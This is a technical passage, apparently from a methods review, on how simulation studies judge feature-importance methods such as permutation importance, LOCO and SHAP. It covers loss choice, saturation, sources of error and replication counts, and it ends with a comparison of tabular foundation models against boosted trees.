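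Squared loss compares the predicted probability with the label. Here $p = 0.1 + 0.7X_1 + 0.1X_2$, and each feature has a variance of 1/4, so the scores are $0.7^2/4 = 0.1225$ for $X_1$ and $0.1^2/4 = 0.0025$ for $X_2$. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Under this loss, conditional importance is the information that a feature adds about the label once the others are known. The conditional scores under four measures of performance are:

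| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Squared loss | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss | 0.275 | 0.010 |
| ROC area | 0.325 | 0.025 |

$X_1$ is 49 times as important as $X_2$ under squared loss, 28 times under log loss and 13 times under the ROC area. The result also depends on whether importance is marginal or conditional. On its own, $X_2$ raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, so its marginal importance under accuracy is 0.05, but its conditional importance is zero.

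Reyero Lobo and colleagues list accuracy among the losses under which a conditional score of zero means that a feature has no information of its own. The example contradicts this. Many different class probabilities lead to the same best guess, so a feature can change the probability without affecting accuracy. A researcher who used accuracy to define the truth would count a method as wrong for detecting $X_2$.

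The rule that permutation importance is twice the LOCO score also fails outside squared loss. Under log loss, the true function's permutation importance for $X_1$ is 0.627, which is 2.3 times its LOCO score, and the factor for $X_2$ is 2.03. Doubling the true LOCO scores before comparing them with permutation importances would therefore leave an error even for a perfect method.

The choice of loss may change the ranking of features less often than the size of their scores. When Giesecke and colleagues replaced log loss with squared loss in their classification test, the scores shrank but the ranking stayed the same.

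### Log-odds and probabilities

The example is also additive on the log-odds scale. $X_1$ raises the log-odds by 3.58 and $X_2$ raises them by 0.81, a ratio of 4.4, while the ratio of their effects on the probability is 7. SHAP software for boosted trees explains the log-odds by default, so a researcher who checked its values against effects on the probability would wrongly conclude that a perfect explanation contained an error.

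Features can even rank in opposite orders on the two scales. Suppose one feature moves the log-odds from −7 to −4 in half of the population, and another moves them from −0.5 to 0.5 in the other half. The first has three times the effect on the log-odds. But it raises the probability only from 0.1% to 1.8%, while the second raises it from 38% to 62%, an effect 14 times as large.

The coefficients of a logistic formula can serve as the truth but, as in regression, a coefficient alone ignores how much its feature varies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues include the squared coefficient, for standardised features, among the importance scores that meet their minimal axiom. In the example, this score is 20 times as large for $X_1$ as for $X_2$, compared with 49 times under squared loss.

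Unlike linear coefficients, logistic coefficients change when an independent feature is left out of the model. Without $X_1$, the probability of class 1 is 0.55 when $X_2 = 1$ and 0.45 when $X_2 = 0$, so the coefficient of $X_2$ falls from 0.81 to 0.40. There is no confounding, and the effect on the probability is still 0.1. The coefficient shrinks because averaging over $X_1$ brings the probabilities closer to one half, where a given change in probability corresponds to a smaller change in log-odds. A single-feature model that returns 0.40 is therefore correct, and the difference from 0.81 is not an error.

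### Large coefficients and saturation

In a regression simulation, the researcher sets the noise separately from the coefficients, but in a logistic model the size of the coefficients determines how random the labels are. When the coefficients are large, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the logistic scheme produces almost the same labels as the threshold scheme.

For log-odds of $k(2X_1 + X_2)$ with standard normal features, the total predictive value under squared loss is about 0.11 at $k = 1$, 0.21 at $k = 5$ and 0.23 at $k = 10$, and it can never exceed 0.25. Doubling $k$ from 5 to 10 therefore adds only about 8% to the total, whereas doubling the coefficients of a linear regression formula would multiply every true score by four.

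A signal-to-noise ratio of 4, which some regression studies use, is extreme for binary labels. If the log-odds are normal with mean zero, their standard deviation must be nearly 8 for the variance of the probability to be four times the remaining variance of the label. About 70% of the rows then have a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95.

In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested scores for a feature's contribution to accuracy and to unfair predictions, using 1,000 simulated rows and ten features. Five features have coefficients of about 5, which produce probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95 in about 88% of rows. The other five, which they call irrelevant, have small random coefficients, so these features have weak effects rather than none.

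Little and colleagues found that importance scores varied more for classification than for regression, and suggested that hard decision boundaries were the cause. But the two tasks also differed in how much information each row contained about the underlying formula. Their regression outcome had a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 100, so each value was almost exactly the formula's output, while a label shows only which of two classes the row belongs to.

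Saturation also makes the scores tiny. Giesecke and colleagues used their regression formula as the log-odds in a logistic function, which gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 15. AICO scores a feature by the median change in loss when a typical value replaces the real one. In most rows, even a large change in the log-odds leaves the probability close to 0 or 1, so the median in one run was 0.0000004 for the strongest driver and about $10^{-17}$ for the weakest. AICO detected the weakest driver at the 5% level in all ten runs with 100,000 test rows, in five with 10,000, and in none with 1,000.

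### Rare classes and label noise

Accuracy is a poor basis for the true importance when a class is as rare as 5%. Suppose that 5% of borrowers default, and that a feature that half of borrowers have raises the risk from 2% to 8%. The most accurate prediction is "no default" with or without the feature, so the feature has no importance under accuracy. Under squared loss, its importance is 0.0009, or 1.9% of the label's variance. Used alone, it raises the area under the ROC curve from 0.5 to 0.66.

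To make a class rarer, a researcher usually lowers the constant term of the log-odds. This doesn't change the coefficients, but it does change the true scores. Subtracting 3 from every log-odds value in the earlier example reduces the share of class 1 from 50% to 12%. The conditional score of $X_1$ under squared loss falls from 0.1225 to 0.0143, while that of $X_2$ stays at about 0.0026, so their ratio drops from 49 to 5.5. As with correlation, the researcher has to recompute the true scores for every setting.

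Label noise has a simpler effect if it strikes every row equally. When someone flips each label with probability $r$, the probability of class 1 becomes

$$p'(x) = r + (1-2r)\,p(x),$$

so every true score under squared loss shrinks by a factor of $(1-2r)^2$. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces all the scores by 36% and preserves their proportions. In regression, by contrast, independent noise leaves the scores under squared loss unchanged.

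One-sided label noise can change which features are important. If a hospital misses 40% of true cases, the four probabilities in the example become 0.54, 0.48, 0.12 and 0.06. The best guess for rows with $X_1 = 1$ then depends on $X_2$, and the conditional importance of $X_2$ under accuracy rises from 0 to 0.01. If the error rate depends on a feature outside the formula, such as which clinic recorded the diagnosis, that feature becomes a real predictor of the recorded label. The researcher then has to decide whether true importance means importance for predicting the recorded label or the disease.

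### The Bank of Spain study

Alonso and Carbó, two economists at the Bank of Spain, used the cluster scheme in 2022 to test explanations of credit models. To their knowledge, their study was the first to assess the accuracy of importance scores for a whole dataset. Each of their 250 datasets had 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, of whom 3% to 7% defaulted.

They drew each feature separately for defaulters and non-defaulters, from normal, uniform, Cauchy, beta or gamma distributions. Then they added noise to 50–95% of its values, moved 50–95% to other rows regardless of class, and deleted 30–75%. They set the true ranking by summing four defects: these three shares and the overlap between the two distributions.

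One reason why this sum is a poor measure of importance is that the damage multiplies. Take two features with the same overlap, and count every noisy, moved or deleted value as lost. With shares of 50%, 95% and 30%, the sum is 1.75, and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 1.75% of the values survive. With shares of 70%, 70% and 40%, the sum is 1.80, but 5.4% survive. The ranking puts the first feature higher although the second keeps three times as many intact values. (Noisy values keep some information, so the real gap would differ.)

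Alonso and Carbó used two models, XGBoost with 80 shallow trees and a neural network with four hidden layers. They tuned both on only 20 of the datasets to save computing time. XGBoost predicted better in every dataset, with an average ROC area of 0.881 against 0.831 for the neural network. Alonso and Carbó measured permutation importance by the drop in ROC area.

SHAP had a clear lead on rank-biased overlap only for XGBoost, and even then the results varied widely between datasets. With the heavier weight on the top features, the overlap ranged from 0.337 to 0.867 for SHAP and from 0.297 to 0.782 for permutation importance. In one dataset shown in detail, SHAP ranked the right feature first but put the true second and third features 10th and 15th.

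They also compared sizes, by correlating each method's scores with the summed defects. A good method should give a strongly negative correlation, since more defects mean less importance. The averages, with the range over datasets, were:

| Model | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −0.80 (−0.87 to −0.70) | −0.62 (−0.74 to −0.48) |
| Neural network | −0.58 (−0.77 to −0.35) | −0.53 (−0.69 to −0.32) |

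SHAP's lead when scores are compared by size may partly reflect the units its scores are in. A method whose scores happen to be more linearly related to the summed defects gets a stronger correlation without being more accurate. This can't explain SHAP's lead on rank-biased overlap, which uses only the order of the features.

The study's main limitation is that its features are almost uncorrelated. All the correlations lie within about ±0.10, because the features are independent within each class, defaults are rare and the damage weakens any remaining correlation. Real credit data contain many related features, such as income and loan size, and both methods under test break the correlations between features when they alter a value. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the results could change with stronger correlations and leave that test to later work. They also say that milder damage would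 have produced better scores. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer SHAP on a real loan portfolio.

### Later tests on classification

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) focused on correlated features in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. They simulated 50 features, with a correlation of 0.8 between related features, and generated outcomes from five formulas, one of them for classification. They trained a neural network on 100 to 1,000 rows and compared ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version, which predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part the prediction misses. For class labels, they measured the change in log loss.

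Ordinary and conditional permutation were about equally good at ranking drivers above the other features. But ordinary permutation flagged too many irrelevant features, while the conditional version kept false positives at the intended 5% across the formulas. Comparing only the rankings, as the Bank of Spain study mostly did, would have missed this difference.

Giesecke and colleagues provide a closer comparison between the two types of outcome, since they used the same features and the same underlying formula for both. They trained networks on a million rows, tested them on 500,000, and repeated this ten times. With seven nulls, each method had 70 chances of a false positive at the 5% level:

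| Test | False positives, regression | False positives, classification |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional permutation test | 5 | 5 |
| Holdout randomization test | 4 | 5 |
| LOCO | 2 | 33 |

All four tests found every driver in every run for both outcomes. Giesecke and colleagues suggest that LOCO fails because it compares two separately trained networks, whose small differences don't cancel out.

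Saturation probably makes this worse. When most rows almost certainly belong to class 0, the network that predicts slightly lower probabilities has the smaller loss on most of them, whether or not it had access to the null feature. With 500,000 test rows, this advantage is statistically significant even when it is tiny. Either network could have it, which would fit a false positive rate of 47%. If this explanation is right, smaller coefficients would lower LOCO's error rate, and the poor result reflects the formula as much as LOCO.

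## Sources of error in the estimated scores

Giesecke and colleagues found that LOCO wrongly flagged null features in nearly half of their classification tests. These errors could come from the importance method, the neural networks it compared, or chance variation across the ten runs. Researchers can separate these causes in a simulation because they control the formula, the model and the number of runs.

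### Model error and estimation error

Let $\varphi_\infty$ be the score that a method would give the same fitted model if it had unlimited evaluation rows and did no random sampling. The difference between the true and the estimated score then splits into two parts:

$$\psi - \varphi = \underbrace{(\psi - \varphi_\infty)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(\varphi_\infty - \varphi)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

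Model error arises because the fitted model isn't the best possible predictor. Estimation error comes from the limited number of evaluation rows and from random steps such as shuffling. Dividing the error into these two parts assumes that $\psi$ is the quantity the method is meant to estimate. If it isn't, the difference between $\psi$ and that quantity adds a third part, which more data does not remove.

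In the example $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, the true permutation importance of $X_1$ is 8. If training produced the model $1.8X_1 + X_2$, unlimited evaluation rows would give $X_1$ a score of 7.2, so the model error is 0.8. One shuffle of 200 rows might give 7.5, an estimation error of −0.3. The total error is then 0.5, less than the model error, because the two errors partly cancel. They could as easily have had the same sign, since the score from a single shuffle of 200 rows has a standard error of about 0.8 here.

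*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) further divides the model error of permutation importance into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training samples, and variance is the scatter from one training sample to the next. Training several models and averaging their scores reduces the variance but not the bias.

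### LOCO's error comes from two models

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, by Paillard and colleagues, derives a simple expression for the error of LOCO. It uses the excess risk of a model, which is its expected loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with the same features. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ that of the model retrained without feature $j$, then

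$$\varphi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The last term is random error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Each model's measured loss is the lowest possible loss, plus the model's excess risk, plus random error from the test rows. LOCO subtracts one measured loss from the other. The two lowest possible losses differ by exactly $\psi_j$, so the result is $\psi_j$, plus the difference in excess risk, plus random error.

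Two bad models can therefore give a correct score if they are equally bad. The linear regression on Friedman 1, with unlimited data, shows both outcomes:

| Feature left out | Excess risk without it | Excess risk of full model | Error of LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 3.16 | 5.89 | −2.73 |
| $X_3$ | 3.67 | 5.89 | −2.22 |
| $X_4$ | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0 |

The regression cannot represent the valley in $X_3$ or the interaction of $X_1$ with $X_2$. Leaving out $X_4$, whose effect is a straight line, changes neither error, so both cancel when LOCO compares the regressions with and without $X_4$. Without $X_3$, there is no valley to represent, so that error affects only the full regression and does not cancel. LOCO therefore misses all of $X_3$'s importance.

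The true score of a null feature is zero, so LOCO measures only the difference in excess risk between the models with and without it. This difference probably caused LOCO's false positives in the tests by Giesecke and colleagues. The difference is often negative, because the model without the null feature has one fewer feature with which to fit noise.

Earlier theory treated the excess risks as negligible, which requires the model's prediction error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Du and colleagues rely on the same rate for the confidence intervals of their own score. Paillard and colleagues consider this rate unrealistic for flexible models with many features, and cite theory in which the error of large neural networks shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $d$ features. Even at exactly that rate, halving the error with 20 features would take about four million times as many rows.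 Paillard and colleagues concede that data with a simpler hidden structure may be easier to learn. Their own test functions were evidently easier, since both of their model types predicted almost perfectly after training on 30,000 noise-free rows.

### Explaining an ensemble

If the model's excess risk is the main problem, a better model should improve the scores. An analyst who has trained ten models can average their importance scores, or she can average their predictions and score the combined model once. The two methods give different results because the loss isn't linear. For example, if two models are off by +1 and −1 on every row, each has an excess risk of 1 under squared loss. Averaging their predictions cancels the errors and removes this excess risk, while averaging their scores leaves it in the calculation.

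For $B$ models whose predictions have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, Paillard and colleagues derive that combining the models first multiplies LOCO's error under squared loss by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

apart from the term in $n^{-1/2}$. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. This looks too optimistic as a general rule. The proof drops the squared biases of the full and restricted models, as if they were always equal, and in the regression example they differ by 2.22 for $X_3$. Averaging many linear regressions would not recover that valley.

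The experiments used Friedman 1, the g-function and the Ishigami function, each with 20 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The features had a correlation of 0.3 in the last two. The models were random forests and neural networks with three hidden layers, and each setting was repeated with 100 random seeds. The importance estimated from 100,000 rows served as the truth. This estimate can still contain some excess risk, so the exact scores would have been a safer reference for Friedman 1, where they are easy to derive.

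For both LOCO and SAGE, scoring the combined model generally gave a lower mean squared error and a higher ROC area than averaging the members' scores. The gain was larger when the members differed in their training rows than when they differed only in random settings. When only the random settings differed, neural networks gained more than forests, probably because a network's starting weights matter more than the random choice of features at each split in a forest. Averaging the scores sometimes gave lower variance, but it had higher bias and total error.

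Conditional permutation importance hardly benefited. It uses the same model for both losses, so the excess risks cancel in the calculation.

The team also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance when combined and 54% on average individually. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass scored clearly above zero under the combined model, but their averaged scores had error bars that largely overlapped zero. No true scores exist for these data, so this example is only a plausible illustration.

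### Separating the sources

Each kind of error responds to a different change in the simulation:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use the true function as the model | Model error disappears |
| Add evaluation rows and keep the model | Estimation error shrinks |
| Add training rows | Model error from limited data shrinks |
| Switch to another family of models | Model error from a poor fit to the formula changes |

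Replacing the fitted model with the true function is the most informative of these changes, and usually the easiest. If the scores are still wrong, the cause is estimation error, a mismatch of definitions or a bug in the code. LOCO needs care because it uses two models. In the example where $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and the proxy $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$, the best predictor without $X_1$ is $0.6X_2$. Keeping the true function and setting $X_1$ to zero would instead give a score of 1, but the correct LOCO score is 0.64.

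Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, studied two kinds of curve that show how predictions change with a feature. Partial dependence averages the predictions over the other features, and accumulated local effects add up small changes within narrow intervals. These curves have the same two sources of error as importance scores. The team computed the curves of the true function from samples of 10 to 1,000,000 rows, 50 times for each size. For $X_1$ in Friedman 1, the mean squared error of partial dependence fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. For $X_4$, which has no interactions, the error was negligible at every size.

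To separate estimation variance from the variance due to training, researchers in one simulation study kept each trained model fixed, drew 30 new datasets and recomputed the curves. The variance among these curves is the estimation variance, and subtracting it from the total leaves the variance due to training. For an XGBoost model deliberately overfitted to Friedman 1 and evaluated on held-out rows, estimation accounted for 13% of the variance of the partial dependence of $X_1$ and about two thirds of the variance of its accumulated local effects. More evaluation rows would therefore have improved the estimate of accumulated local effects much more than that of partial dependence. The same procedure works for importance scores.

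Changing the model family is a cruder test. If a linear regression misses a driver but boosted trees find it, the importance method is probably sound. If every family misses it, the driver may be too weak for the sample size, and adding training rows will show whether that is the reason.

A study should also report how well its models predict. In a simulation with squared loss, the excess risk is the test error minus the noise variance, so a researcher can check how much of LOCO's error it explains. The share of variance explained, which is the usual measure, is harder to interpret. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a perfect model explains 50% of the outcome's variance, so a model that explains 45% has an excess risk of 5% of that variance. This is more than twice the importance of a driver that contributes 2%, even though the model looks close to perfect.

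### Training rows or held-out rows

Heiß and colleagues also asked whether analysts should compute their curves on the training rows or on held-out ones. They used three formulas, with datasets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows, and fitted XGBoost and a smooth additive model, each in well-tuned and overfitted versions. They repeated every combination 30 times and compared three strategies. In the first, they trained on all the rows and computed the curves on the same rows. In the second, they trained on 80% of the rows and computed the curves on the other 20%. The third was five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn and averages the five curves.

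For partial dependence, using the training rows caused no noticeable bias, even with overfitted models. Variance was usually higher with the small held-out set and lowest with cross-validation. For one feature in an overfitted XGBoost model with 1,250 rows, the variance was 0.226 on the training rows, 0.242 on the held-out rows and 0.129 with cross-validation. The team concludes that training rows are safe to use in practice and often preferable.

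This conclusion doesn't apply to importance scores that depend on the loss. Molnar and colleagues state that permutation importance needs unseen data. Suppose that the earlier model, which gave the null feature $X_3$ a coefficient of 0.5 by accident, came from a least-squares regression. The permutation score of $X_3$ is zero on fresh rows but about 0.5 on the training rows, because there the coefficient fits the noise that produced it, and shuffling $X_3$ destroys that fit. Partial dependence is less sensitive to this problem, probably because it never compares predictions with outcomes. Cross-validation suits both methods, since it uses every row for evaluation but never evaluates a model on the rows it was trained on.

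### Extrapolation

One kind of model error affects permutation importance but doesn't show up in the test error. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, their values are nearly always close together. Shuffling $X_1$ gives about a third of the rows a larger gap between the two values than 99.7% of real rows have. The training data contain almost no rows with such large gaps, so the model has to extrapolate, and the importance score depends on those predictions. Ordinary test rows rarely have such large gaps either, so a model can predict them very well and still give misleading importance scores.

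*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation misleads when an analyst fits a flexible model to correlated features. It demonstrates this with a linear formula of ten features, of which only the first two are correlated. Several independent features have the same coefficient as the correlated pair and serve as a reference. Permuting one feature of the pair creates combinations of values that are absent from the training data. A correctly specified linear regression extends its straight line to these combinations and stays accurate, whereas a tree repeats the average of its nearest leaf. The paper's remedy is to train at least one more model, as LOCO does.

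In a simulation, using the true function as the model removes this error. On real data, the right answer may be impossible to specify. Molnar and colleagues point out that the average outcome is undefined for combinations of features that never occur, so the true permutation importance can be undefined too.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a diagnostic for random forests. It works as follows:

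1. Add a baseline feature of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each row, find the training rows that share its leaf in each tree, and compute the average distance to them. These are the rows that determine the prediction, so a large distance means extrapolation.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature, which is independent of everything else.
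4. Test whether the distances in step 2 differ from those in step 3, by randomly swapping the two values within each row many times and recomputing the average difference.

In a simulation with eight features, the two correlated features had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated.

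In another simulation, six features formed two blocks of three, with a correlation of 0.75 within each block, and the other two features were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, whereas conditional permutation importance, which Foote and Krizanc took as the truth, ranked them first. Part of this disagreement arises because the two scores are defined differently. If the outcome is the sum of the eight features, each with a variance of 1, then the true permutation importance is 2 for all of them, while the true conditional score is 2 for the independent features but only 0.71 for the others. In that case, the forest's ranking of the independent features below the rest was an error, but the two kinds of score would differ greatly for the correlated features even with a perfect model.

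A low p-value shows that the forest is extrapolating, but not that its scores are wrong. The test also loses power when there are many features, because all distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc saw this as they increased the number of features from 10 to 250, with 50 to 150 rows. They suggest first condensing the features into a few combinations, which changes what the scores describe.

### How many replications are enough

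A simulation's results also depend on the random numbers that it drew. The Monte Carlo standard error measures this: it is the standard deviation that a reported result would have if the researcher repeated the whole simulation many times. For an average over $R$ replications with standard deviation $s$, and for a proportion $p$, it is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}.$$

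If Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.2 across replications, estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes 400 replications. Checking that 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time takes 1,900 replications for a standard error of half a percentage point. Morris and colleagues found that only four of 87 published simulation studies gave any reason for their number of replications.

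The standard deviation is unknown beforehand, but a pilot run can supply it. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), a preprint on how questionable practices can make any method look superior, ran 100 pilot simulations per condition. The largest variance of a single squared prediction error was about 0.2. With 10,000 test rows per replication and a target standard error of 0.0001, the preprint arrived at

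$$R = \frac{0.2}{10{,}000 \times 0.0001^2} = 2{,}000.$$

This formula treats all test rows as independent, although the rows in one replication share a fitted model and its mistakes. Estimating the variance from the pilot's replication averages is safer. Importance scores require variance estimates across replications, because each replication yields only one correlation or one maximum deviation.

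Fixing the number of replications in advance prevents a researcher from stopping when her favourite method is ahead. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set its numbers from a pilot and did not change them after seeing any main result. It used 150 or 200 replications for the slow foundation models and 500 for the established methods. It also ran an oracle alongside the fitted models. The oracle has no model error, so its results show the effect of chance alone.

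Comparisons need fewer replications if all methods analyse the same simulated datasets. Morris and colleagues recommend this because an unusually difficult dataset then affects every method alike. The standard error of the difference between methods A and B is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r s_A s_B}{R}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their results across datasets. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and $r$ is 0.8, then 50 replications give a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.040 for separate datasets. Separate datasets would need five times as many replications for the same precision. A study that reports only one standard error per method hides this advantage, and its readers may dismiss a real difference as noise.

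The replications must also be independent, and careless programming can make them dependent. Morris and colleagues show that restarting the random-number generator one draw further along for each replication produces datasets that share most of their values. They advise setting the seed once and saving the generator's state before each replication. The saved state lets a researcher rerun any replication that failed or gave a strange score.

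### Confidence intervals for ranks

An analyst with only one dataset cannot draw hundreds more, but she can estimate how much chance might have changed her ranking. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) kept one XGBoost model of the bike rentals fixed and computed mean absolute SHAP from 1,000 samples of 50 rows each. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and the working day swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

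One method compares every pair of features with a paired t-test on the row-by-row scores and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number it significantly beats. Among five features, one that loses to one other and beats two ranks second or third. In simulations, intervals meant to contain all the true ranks 90% of the time did so almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Simple bootstrap intervals, which resample the scores and record the range of ranks, sometimes contained all the true ranks less than 90% of the time.

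Null features make the rank intervals very wide. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of exactly zero, and each of their intervals covered all 31 bottom ranks.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, object that correcting for comparisons between every pair of features loses too much statistical power. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs. Their procedure tests whether the top-ranked feature really scores higher than all those below it, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first failure. The features that passed are in the right order with at least the chosen probability. The calculation accounts for the analyst having picked the features by their observed rank, so it needs no further correction. It assumes that the scores are independent. Scores from most methods aren't strictly independent, but the procedure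 remained valid in their experiments.

In both methods, the "true" rank is normally the rank a feature would have if the fitted model were evaluated on unlimited data, so the intervals cover only estimation error. Neuhof and Benjamini also show a version that includes the variance from training. It retrains the model many times and treats each model's scores as one observation. On real data, the retrained models share many training rows, so their scores vary too little, and Molnar and colleagues propose a correction for this. A simulation can draw new training data for each model, so it doesn't need the correction.

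Retraining still does not account for the model's bias, which can be detected only by comparison with a known truth. Suppose 90% intervals contain the fitted model's own ranks in 95% of replications but the ranks of $\psi$ in only 60%. If the method targets $\psi$, the low coverage is due to model error, and adding evaluation rows would reduce coverage further by narrowing the intervals around the wrong ranks.

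## What large simulation studies have found

A simulation can compare importance methods on the same model, or compare models under the same importance method. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, two researchers at Adobe, compared models to find out whether tabular foundation models, which often predict better than boosted trees, also give importance scores closer to the truth.

### What a tabular foundation model is

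Boosted trees estimate all their parameters from the analyst's table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on millions of other tables. It takes the analyst's labelled rows and the rows to predict as one input, and returns the predictions in one pass without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Most of those millions of tables are artificial. TabICLv2, one of the two foundation models in the study, saw no real data at all. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe the training, which repeats three steps for about 35 million tables:

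1. Draw a random causal structure, in which each variable is a function of some others plus noise.
2. Generate a table from it, and choose one variable as the outcome and others as features.
3. Hide the outcome in some rows, let the network predict it from the rest of the table, and adjust the parameters to make the hidden values more probable.

*TabPFN* (2025), which explains an earlier model to statisticians, interprets this as approximate Bayesian inference. The artificial tables act as a prior belief about what data look like, and the labelled rows update it.

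The other foundation model, TabPFN-3, also learned only from artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that it beat tuned versions of three boosted-tree packages in more than 80% of comparisons on a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Refitting such a model without a feature only requires deleting a column from the input.

### The simulated data

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave every feature one of four roles:

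| Role | Part in the formula | Number out of 10 | Number out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Enters alone or in an average | 2 | 10 |
| Redundant | Enters as an average with a signal | 1 | 5 |
| Proxy | None, but paired with a signal | 1 | 5 |
| Null | None | 6 | 30 |

All features are normal with variance 1, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Let $T_k$ be the $k$-th signal, or its average with its redundant partner. The four formulas are:

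- Linear: the sum of all $T_k$.
- Threshold: the same sum, with negative values of $T_k$ set to zero.
- Nonlinear: a sum whose terms cycle through a square, a sine, an absolute value and a straight line.
- Product: $T_1T_2 + T_3T_4 + \dots$

The 48 scenarios combine two sample sizes, two feature counts, three correlations and four formulas. With ten features, each formula has at most two terms, and the product formula is a single product.

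Each kind of term has its own exact formula for the true scores. The predictive value of a group $S$ for a term $g(T)$ equals the covariance of $g(T)$ and $g(T')$, where $T$ and $T'$ are two draws that share the features in $S$ and are otherwise independent. For normal features it depends only on the variance $a$ of each draw and the covariance $t$ between them. For a squared term it is $2t^2$, and for $\sin(2T)$ it is

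$$\tfrac12\left[e^{-4(a-t)} - e^{-4(a+t)}\right].$$

One example is the square of the average of two uncorrelated features. The average has a variance of 0.5, so knowing both features has a value of $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Knowing only one gives $t = 0.25$ and a value of 0.125, a quarter of the total.

The six models were the two foundation models, three boosted-tree packages (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared single-feature refitting with the marginal truth, LOCO with the conditional truth and SAGE with the Shapley truth. They measured F1, RMSE after scaling both sets of scores, and Spearman's correlation, which excluded the null features because their ties would dominate it.

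### Marginal importance

The foundation models had their clearest lead here. The first three numeric columns are averages for the nonlinear formula. The last column is the total absolute score on the product formula divided by the outcome's variance, and its ideal value is zero.

| Model | F1 | Spearman | RMSE | Total on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.019 | 0.32 |
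| XGBoost | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.098 | 6.49 |
| LightGBM | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.067 | 2.13 |
| CatBoost | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.053 | 1.72 |
| Elastic net | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.139 | 0.01 |

Both foundation models also beat every boosted-tree package on the linear and threshold formulas, on all three measures. Their lead was larger with more features. With 50 features, TabPFN-3's F1 was 0.17 above the boosted-tree average. The elastic net did as well as TabPFN-3 on the linear formula, with an F1 of 0.996 against 0.994. Its low total on products doesn't show that it performed well, because a linear model can't detect a product's effect even when there is one.

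### Conditional importance

The models differ most on the product formula under LOCO. The last column of the table gives the share of the formula's variance that each model learned, calculated from its test error. The formula accounts for 80% of the outcome's variance, and TabPFN-3's excess risk was 21.7% of the outcome's variance, so it had learned about 73% of the formula's variance.

| Model | F1 | Spearman | RMSE | Formula learned |
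|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.027 | 73% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.028 | 67% |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.058 | 31% |
| LightGBM | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.054 | 35% |
| CatBoost | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.044 | 50% |
| Elastic net | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.214 | 0% |

XGBoost learned less than half as much as TabPFN-3, but LOCO found almost as many drivers with it. LOCO only has to score a driver above the null features to find it, which is possible even with a rough model. Estimating the sizes of the importance scores accurately takes a better model, and XGBoost's RMSE was about twice TabPFN-3's. This agrees with the theory in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, which links LOCO's error to the excess risks of the fitted models. The elastic net's F1 is no better than that of picking features at random, which would average about 0.35 over these scenarios.

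On the nonlinear formula, every model except the elastic net had an F1 between 0.90 and 0.91, while Spearman's correlation was 0.81 and 0.82 for the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the boosted trees. On the linear formula, the elastic net came first on every measure, as one would expect from a model that assumes a linear relationship.

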